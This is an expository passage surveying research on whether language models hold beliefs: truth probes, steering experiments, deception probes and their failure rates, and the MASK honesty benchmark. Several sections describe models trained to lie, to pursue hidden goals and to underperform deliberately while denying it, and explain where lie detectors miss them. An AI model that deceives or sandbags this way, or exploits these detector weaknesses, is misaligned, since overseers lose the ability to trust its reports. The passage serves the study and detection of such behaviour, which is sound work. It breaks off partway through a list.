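Many properties other than truth satisfy the consistency condition of contrast-consistent search (CCS), at least roughly. If most people in the West believe a statement, most of them don't believe its negation, and the same goes for what a character in a story believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that such methods missed the model's knowledge when some other feature was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing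 of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to the step that subtracts the averages. That step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement, "Yes" versus "No", but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

The pretence objection therefore also applies to the model's internal representations. Readings taken from them can be coherent because they track what someone else believes.

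### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. A representation can meet each of their four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them, the more helpful they think it is to call it belief-like.

They ask for accuracy because one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They considered asking only that the readings be reasonable given the training data, since a model could be trained on nothing but lies, but rejected this because it is much harder to test. Davidson made a similar assumption about people. Someone interpreting an unknown language should start by assuming its speakers are right about whether there are chairs in the room, but needn't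 assume they are right about monetary policy.

An implanted claim is usually false, so a tester can't use it to check accuracy. She first has to show, using ordinary facts, that the probe's readings track what the model takes to be true. Only then can she use them to test the implanted claim. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend the same order, testing true beliefs first and systematically false ones later.

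Coherence requires that readings agree across rephrasings and negations, and that the same method of reading work on compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a probe gave a high reading for "Seven is larger than two" and a low one for "Two is at most seven", there would be no good answer to what the model believed. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

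Uniformity matters mostly for practical reasons. If one method works across subjects, a researcher can train a probe on statements about cities and use it on subjects where she doesn't know the answers. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But researchers would have trouble reading them. Poor uniformity therefore counts more against the usefulness of a probe than against the existence of beliefs.

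They require that the model use the representation, because beliefs guide action. Without this requirement, a probe could pick up information that the model computes and then ignores. The test for use is an intervention. The researcher changes the activations that seem to register p and sees whether the model behaves as if it had changed its mind about p. In one of their examples, the researcher pushes the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. A user who wants to save money then asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one. If the model recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was probably relying on the altered state.

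This test is harder to run for belief than for grammar, where a model made to represent "people" as singular should write "is" after it. The effect a changed belief should have depends on the model's aims and its other beliefs. More accurate beliefs about record players would help both an honest model and a deceptive one pursue their aims better, but the two would give a customer different advice.

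The grammar example resembles the case Harding addressed in 2023. She proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* it in the right way, and the pattern must be able to *misrepresent* the property. Information corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy, and their use criterion is close to hers. They consider misrepresentation redundant in their own list, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong value. Harding has no criteria corresponding to their coherence and uniformity.

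None of the four requirements covers how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another, a question Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. They are reluctant to demand stability while training is changing the weights, but they think it may be reasonable to require that some beliefs stay in place when new information arrives within a conversation. They note that philosophers agree much less about requirements over time than about those at a single moment. The lack of a requirement over time complicates an intervention test, which compares a model before and after a change.

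### Swapping true for false

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test of whether models use their representations of truth, on Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They first looked for where a model represents the truth of a statement. Their prompt gave two labelled examples about cities and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied its activations into the first run, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

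Copying activations had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark studied the activations over the statement's last word and full stop, where the model has read the whole claim but has not yet answered.

They then trained probes on simple statements about cities and about the sizes of numbers, and tested them on other subjects as well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false for "x is larger than y" was roughly the reverse of the one for "x is smaller than y". In the larger model, the two directions were aligned. In both models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

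The probes weren't simply detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated for negated statements about cities (−0.63) and Spanish words (−0.89). Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

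For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark scaled each truth direction so that, as the probe measures it, adding the direction turns the average false statement into the average true one. They added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model for its verdict. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is:

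effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A result of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives some of the results, where "averages" means the difference between the average activations.

| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
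|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

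The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates true from false examples. If the model's truth direction overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted direction may classify statements well but poorly match the one the model uses. As Herrmann and Levinstein argued, a probe's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction the probe found.

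Large steering effects also call for caution. The probes in the last row of the table were trained on text that had nothing to do with truth, but steering with them had a large effect on the smaller model. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated (0.95) in the unnegated Spanish statements. A tester who had only that result might have concluded that the model was using a representation of truth.

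Marks and Tegmark also measured an outcome very close to the change they made. They altered the state that seems to register a statement as true, then asked the model whether that statement was true. This is like asking the model for the temperature again in the baking test, and it provides little evidence about the repair budget.

### Effects on other statements and on behaviour

Schouten and colleagues tested whether altering how a model represents some sentences changes how it represents a related one. They gave the models premises followed by a hypothesis. For example, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis that New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations of the premises along a direction towards falsehood and left those of the hypothesis alone.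 They then used the same direction to measure how true the model now represented the hypothesis to be.

Readings fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them. A person who came to doubt the premises would shift their confidence in the same directions. The change is small compared with the intervention, which was as large as the distance between the average representations of true and false statements. But a model may well know about New York's winters without the premises, so a small change could be reasonable.

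Schouten and colleagues altered the text of the premises and left the activations unchanged. For probes trained on hypotheses without premises, adding an unrelated premise before the hypothesis often moved the reading about as much as adding a relevant one. When the probes were trained on examples with premises, an unrelated premise in Llama 2 7B still had between 56 and 79% of the effect of a relevant one. A tester who measured only the relevant premises would have overestimated how much the model was inferring.

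*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tests a more ordinary behaviour: when a model takes back an answer it has just given. Models tended to retract answers that they represented internally as incorrect, even when those answers were correct. Steering towards "correct" suppressed retractions, while steering towards "incorrect" made them much more common. Models steered towards "incorrect" were also more likely to continue after the answer with information they could check it against, such as a person's birthplace. Someone who began to doubt her answer might well do the same, so this is better evidence of a belief-like role than a change from "TRUE" to "FALSE".

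Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements together. They trained probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the output of single *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Accuracy was high in large models, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked consistently across subjects.

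The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays. That conclusion is reasonable if one holds such an account and accepts moderate coherence as enough. The findings give weaker support for attributing any particular belief to a model, because a direction can work well on average while the readings for cakes and ovens contradict each other.

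### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two possible outputs rates every statement as true or false to some degree. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also included statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Because Staakess is invented, no model could have learned anything about it.

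Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let several existing probes abstain when a statement didn't clearly fit "true" or "false". The probes still often classified the invented statements as one or the other with confidence. The researchers then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" that could use any token in the sentence. These did much better, including on subjects outside their training data. The models evidently carried a signal for "neither" that differed from those for "true" and "false".

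The directions for "true" and "false" were also nearly unrelated, rather than opposite. The best probes gave an effective rank of 1.93, on a measure where 1 would mean the directions lay on a single line and 2 would mean they were unrelated and of equal size. Moving a statement away from "true" therefore doesn't necessarily move it towards "false", and a researcher who steers along a single line may be producing something more like ignorance than disbelief.

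The distinction matters for implanted claims because a model may start out either rejecting the claim or having no view on it. Before the training that implants the claim, it probably rejects 450 °F, since its earlier training text gives another temperature, but it has no information about an invented dwarf planet. The probe that gave such a planet a high reading before this training could not register that the model had no view.

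Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a related problem about labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. In that case, a probe trained to label the sentence false is learning what the researchers know rather than what the model knows. If a probe outputs 0.5, the model may be uncertain, or the probe may be unable to classify the sentence.

They also improved on the usual steering experiment by adding a control. They changed the activations just before the end of a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured how the log-probability of "Latvia" differed between a push towards truth and a push away from it. They did the same for random words of equal length and subtracted:

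specific effect = (difference for the correct word) − (difference for the random words)

Without the subtraction, an intervention that disturbed every word would look like an effect on truth. In units of the unexplained variation, the effect was 0.439 for their own "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference of averages. Marks and Tegmark had found that the difference of averages worked best, but they measured the choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE" and compared different methods, so the results don't directly conflict. The behaviour researchers choose to measure partly determines which direction looks most like the one the model uses.

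### Where a truth direction could come from

Pretraining text isn't labelled as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

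To check this, they used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But an article can correctly report that something didn't happen, so this is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

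Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a very small network on pairs of facts. In a proportion ρ of the pairs, both facts were correct, and in the rest, random answers replaced both. Knowing which kind of pair it is reading helps a network predict the second answer. With a large number of possible answers, the average saving is:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit when half the pairs are correct and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are, but even the smaller saving was enough for the network to develop a direction separating true from false pairs. At 99%, the network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. The direction appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the network became less confident of the correct second answer when the first was wrong.

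Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. It assigned the correct ending of a statement about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Steering the model towards truth at one layer raised that probability, even after false sentences.

In this account, the network learns about the text it is reading as well as about the world. The direction represents whether the surrounding text is reliable, much as the network that Andreas trained on an imaginary encyclopedia inferred which type of author it was reading. Steering along this direction could make the model write like a more reliable author without changing what it has stored about any particular fact. The account also defines truth as agreement with the most frequent answer in the training data. By that definition, 40,000 documents about 450 °F could make the claim register as true just by outnumbering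 the cookbooks.

### Readings that change with context

We would expect a belief to be somewhat sensitive to context. For example, a model that reads that four children are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared truth directions with and without added text. It found that context generally increased the separation between true and false statements, and that relevant text usually changed the directions more than random text did.

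Other changes are harder to explain as learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained a direction on questions with no earlier conversation. It reversed when the conversation included a user's announcement of "opposite day" and a couple of wrong answers. The direction had apparently encoded which answer was expected. The researchers had to include opposite-day prompts in the training data to get the more robust direction described earlier.

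Even that direction reversed for some questions. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot first described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, with false answers registering as true, but it was still right 95% of the time on general science questions. After the user said the conversation had been an evaluation and the chatbot criticised its own replies, the readings moved much of the way back to where they had started.

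CCS was even less robust. Many CCS probes that had scored at least 90% on general questions did worse than chance on the same kind of question after a long conversation. Burns and colleagues had found that CCS withstood a few misleading examples, so its robustness seems to depend on how the context misleads the model. Larger models aren't necessarily easier to read, either. The readings reversed in versions of Gemma with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters but hardly changed in one with 4 billion.

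The same instability affects steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that, with no prior conversation, steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". For questions about consciousness, the effect was much the same before and after the conversation. A tester who finds that steering works in a short prompt therefore has to check it again in the context she wants to draw conclusions about.

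### Steering truth and changing one belief

Moving a model's activations towards truth is quite different from giving it a new belief about cakes. Suppose a researcher adds αw to the activations of every sentence. Before the probe applies σ, each reading changes like this:

w · (a + αw) + b = (w · a + b) + α|w|²

General steering adds the same amount to the truth score of every sentence, including "Cakes bake at 450 °F" and "Chile is not a country". A person changed this way would be more gullible in general. A coherent change of mind about cakes would leave the scores of control claims, such as the one about Chile, unchanged, so general steering necessarily fails the controls.

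The researcher can avoid this by changing the activations of only one sentence, as Marks and Tegmark did, as well as Schouten and colleagues. But pushing "Cakes bake at 350 °F" towards falsehood doesn't give the model another temperature to use. To make the model treat 450 °F as correct, the researcher has to either add a sentence saying so to the text and push it towards truth, or replace the number, much as Steele and colleagues replaced blue with red in the example of Anna's cup. Either change lasts only for that run. The weights still favour 350 °F, so in Chalmers's terms the researcher has altered a current judgement but not any standing belief.

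A careful version of the baking test is still possible within a single run. The researcher would put the sentence "Cakes bake at 450 °F" in the prompt and push only that sentence's activations, first towards truth and then towards falsehood. After each push, she would ask for the repair budget and the boiling point of water. She would then repeat the test with pushes of the same size in a random direction. If the budget rises and falls with the reading, the boiling point doesn't change, and the random push affects neither answer, then the model is using that state as a judgement about baking, at least in the role it is playing at the time.

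## Unedited models whose outputs and internal states disagree

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a model and then looked for consequences. But an unedited model can also give answers that seem to conflict with its activations. Suppose a company that sells very hot ovens uses an ordinary model to chat with customers and instructs it in the prompt to promote the ovens. The model tells a customer that cakes bake best at 450 °F, and a probe of its activations classifies the sentence as false. Several descriptions fit these facts, including the natural one that the model believes one thing and says another.

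### Probes for deception

A *deception probe* works like the truth probes described earlier, except that researchers train it to separate the activations behind honest and deceptive answers. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens, even though the probe's score for an answer is the average across its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in a set of role-playing scenarios.

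Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when lies are rare. If a model gives 10,000 answers and 10 of them are lies, the corrected probe would flag about 7 lies and 100 honest answers.

Summary scores can hide this weakness. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent under pressure. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores higher than a random honest one, was 0.979, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet at a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts in which Gemini falsified something, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe also used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so it could detect signs of deception in the text but could not measure Gemini's internal states.

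*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The design of the system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. Probes matched to one kind of deception often worked better than a general one. Different probes therefore seem to detect different things, and there may be no single internal mark of a lie.

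### A lie needs a belief to contradict

To calculate any of these error rates, researchers have to know what the model believed, so that they can tell lies from honest mistakes. They can't establish this from the answer, because a lie contradicts the belief, or from the probe, which they are testing.

For the same reason, a mismatch can't be the first evidence that models have beliefs. Anyone who says that the oven company's model contradicted its belief must already have identified a belief about cakes in some other way. A sceptic can accept the answer and the probe reading, and conclude only that two measurements disagree. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test their detectors only on lies they can already identify by some method.

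Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

1. The text before the answer clearly supports the statement, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports.
2. The model reliably asserts the statement once the researchers remove a source of pressure and change nothing else.
3. The model did well in training that it could pass only by absorbing the statement.

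Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case where this assumption seems wrong. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the identity. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, even though Gemini says otherwise in an ordinary conversation.

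Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the comparison to multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. They used probes to detect whether the model had abandoned its original choice. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, their most flexible probe was almost perfect, and so was a much simpler measure, the probability that the model would say, when asked, that it had relied on the hint.

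They also asked 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But another language model labeled the answers, and it judged only whether they contained falsehoods, so the result doesn't establish that the models believed anything different from what they wrote.

Researchers have more control when they train a secret into a model themselves, although such a model is no longer unedited. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 of their own and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. One model learned that its user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When the user asked for a French translation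 of a sentence about her trip to the bakery, the model used feminine forms. Like the repair budget, this is a downstream consequence of the belief. The translation is better evidence than the written reasoning, because the training had included examples of what to write in the reasoning.

Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. For the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method, the median fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were evident from that reasoning.

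Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained their probes on about 163,000 transcripts, using many layers and tokens at once. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular secret goal, which only one of them had. Nothing in the text could distinguish the lies from the true denials, but the probe detected 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

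This is good evidence that activations carry information about the particular model and not only about the text. The models' output probabilities also carried that information. When the researchers asked the models whether they had answered truthfully, the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated false denials from honest ones about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

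### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

A model may also get a question wrong while its activations favour the right answer, with no sign of any reason to deceive. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers that a model had generated. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of evidence into a measure of *hidden knowledge*. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and calculate:

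K = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (all pairs)

They compare the K of a probe with the best K they can get from the model's output probabilities. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling each answer true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

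Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Part of this gap may come from the comparison, since the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions and the output measures weren't. Gekhman and colleagues also note that their definition of knowledge ignores related facts. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, but they didn't test such related facts. A hidden answer could therefore be as isolated as one of Stich's rules of grammar, so "knowledge" may be too strong a word for it.

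Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoid the word. They ask whether a particular method can read the answer's first token from the middle layers, and whether the model then selects that token. Selection depends on a margin:

margin = (final score of the correct token) − (final score of its strongest rival)

In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a substantial share of failures had a readable answer and a negative margin. Ruscio and Thompson then raised the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this recovered the first token in the majority of failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. The start of an answer can evidently be readable inside a model without the rest being available.

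### When the internal measure and the answer agree

A model's outputs and internal states often agree. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions along with false suggestions, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They let the models reason in writing and measured how prominent each answer was in the activations throughout.

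To examine one set of activations, they insert it into a separate run in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Paris, those activations count as encoding Paris. The *belief dominance* of an answer is the share of the examined positions and layers that encode it:

BD(answer) = (positions and layers that encode the answer) / (positions and layers examined)

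D = BD(original answer) − BD(suggested answer)

The table gives the median D for factual questions. A positive value favours the model's original answer.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the other answer without suggesting it | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Asserts the other answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
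| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tells the model to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Tells the model to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

An assertion had a much larger effect than a mention, and a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one, as one would expect of a belief. D also predicted the final answer. When the researchers amplified activations for the answer that a model had not chosen, the scores at the final answer moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures include cases where the scores moved but the answer stayed the same.

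These results are evidence that the internal measure and the answer agree, and that the activations help produce the answer. They are weaker evidence of a belief-like representation, because the method detects the topic *Paris*, not the claim that Paris is the capital. Gemma's D was also 0.48 lower with an instruction to defer to the user than with an instruction to trust itself. That is awkward for a belief interpretation, because being told to defer is no reason to think that New York is the capital of France, and a person could comply without changing her mind. Belief dominance may therefore track whichever answer the model is preparing to give, which in Bratman's terms could be something it accepts without believing.

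### Answers under pressure and over time

A model that answers a question consistently at one moment may not keep doing so. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, for example, the model switched to a wrong name after reading that six other AI agents had given that name. In a pilot study, this kind of interference lowered accuracy on the 995 questions from 100% to 33.8%.

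Xu and colleagues thought that a fact would be more secure if the model also knew its *neighbouring facts*, such as other details of the same person's career. They score this as:

S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the share of attempts the model gets right on the target question or on one of its m neighbours. A model that always gives 350 °F for cakes but is right 90% of the time on one neighbouring question and 40% on another would score 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

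In the main tests, the drops were smaller than in the pilot, but they were larger for facts with low scores. Under pressure from other agents, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest. For a version that reasons before answering, the drops were 11.3% and 22.6%, and two other models showed similar gaps.

This fits the idea that a belief belongs to a network of beliefs, and it gives a reason to ask about consequences even when a model always gives the same answer. But S counts correct answers, so it also measures how much the model knows about a subject, and a model that knows more has more grounds for rejecting a wrong name. Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing a few neighbouring facts so that they no longer fit the target, then checking whether the target becomes easier to dislodge.

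Long conversations can shift a model's answers even without a direct challenge. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where choosing a tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed along with their statements, which makes it less likely that only the wording had changed. Such shifts are not necessarily a flaw, since good arguments should sometimes change a person's mind.

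Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model that switches options as the text grows can't be correcting an error. Greater size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did. The same pretraining also increased logical failures, so a model can hold a position more steadily yet reason less well from it.

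Herrmann and Levinstein left open what to require of a model's beliefs over time. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact standard for some simple puzzles. In one puzzle, a model sees sets of three numbers, learns whether each set obeys a hidden rule, and has to list the candidate rules that are still possible. Qwen3.5-9B changed its list in 47% of the cases where it should have kept it, and failed to revise the list after a correction in 60%. Irrelevant text made a correct list wrong in 83.7% of cases. The scoring was strict, and a case counted as a failure if the model failed any of three attempts.

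Reinforcement learning on such puzzles lowered the three rates to 6%, 8% and 18.6%. Steering the activations also reduced failures, by 46.1% across two kinds of puzzle. The original failures therefore don't show that the model couldn't keep track of the evidence.

### What a mismatch could mean

The oven company's model recommends 450 °F, but a probe marks that figure as false. The model could be lying, holding a fragmented belief, speaking as a persona or failing to use information it has stored, or the probe could be misleading. Each explanation predicts different results when a researcher intervenes.

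If the model is lying, removing only the sales instruction should bring back 350 °F. The model should also rely on 350 °F where doing so wouldn't lose a sale, such as when working out why a customer's cakes burned. But a trained reflex might also disappear with the instruction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests a way to tell a lie from a reflex, using the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A researcher can likewise change what the customer knows, for example by having the customer mention owning three reliable cookbooks. A liar would then have a reason to change its story, while a reflex would produce the same sentence.

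A fragmented model might give one temperature when instructed to sell ovens and another when giving baking advice. To distinguish this from lying, a researcher can leave the sales instruction in place, show the model its own baking advice and ask again. A fragmented model may correct itself, whereas a lying model still has the same reason to give the sales answer of 450 °F. *DERELAB* (2026) contains a possible case of fragmentation. GPT-5-mini recognized that new evidence weakened a conclusion 95.4% of the time, but its answers about whether the conclusion still followed were right only 20.3% of the time.

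The model might instead be making the recommendation in character, for example as an enthusiastic salesman in an advertisement. To check, the researcher can end the role-play but keep the incentive to sell. In one set of deception scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its character when told it could stop role-playing. A model that was lying to make a sale would have no reason to stop when told this.

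The probe reading can also depend on the persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal. A tester therefore has to take the reading while the model is in the persona that made the statement.

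If the model has stored the right temperature and fails to use it, removing the sales instruction won't help, but rewording the question or offering 350 °F as an option might. Ruscio and Thompson found that a model could answer a question correctly in one format and fail in another. When they copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, support for the right answer carried over. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses only outputs to test whether a model has stored a fact at all, by prompting it to reproduce the fact in its original context.

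Too strong a hint can give a model the information that the hint was meant to recover. One of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it. The probe hardly detected these denials (AUROC 0.63) until the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour, when the AUROC rose to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, or it may have given the model new evidence of the behaviour.

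Finally, the probe may respond to something other than belief. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, and a false answer with strong associations can produce states much like those of a true one. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the advantage of using the model's own activations was only about 5%, so such probes may mostly measure how hard a question is for any model.

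The same comparison is also a control for the cake reading. If a probe on a second model's activations flags the recommendation just as well, the reading is poor evidence about the first model in particular. The researcher should also steer along the probe's direction. If this changes the reading but not the diagnosis of the burnt cakes, there is no reason to treat the reading as the belief that the recommendation contradicts.

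## What the test means for measuring honesty

Whether the oven company's model lied to its customer depends on what it believed about cakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a common philosophical definition, under which a speaker lies if she makes a statement she believes is false and intends her audience to accept it as true.

A true statement can be a lie under this definition. Suppose synthetic documents have really convinced a model that cakes bake at 450 °F. If the model tells a customer 450 °F, it is wrong but honest. If it says 350 °F because the customer plainly wants the usual figure, it is lying, even though 350 °F is correct.

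Every honesty evaluation therefore includes some measure of belief, even if its designers never mention one. A quiz with an answer key measures honesty only if the model believes the answers in the key. Ren and colleagues argue that such quizzes measure accuracy instead, and they cite a 2023 Anthropic document that defined honesty evaluations in terms of accurate and factual information. A model could improve on such a test just by learning more facts. The model with the implanted baking claim would lose marks for sincerely giving its recipe.

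### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure beliefs directly. It has 1,500 cases, each about a claim with a checkable answer, and 500 of them are private so that developers can't train on them. Most cases go through these steps:

1. Put the model under pressure to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil. Record its statement, S.
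2. In separate conversations, ask a neutral question about the same claim three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers vary, record that the model has no clear belief.
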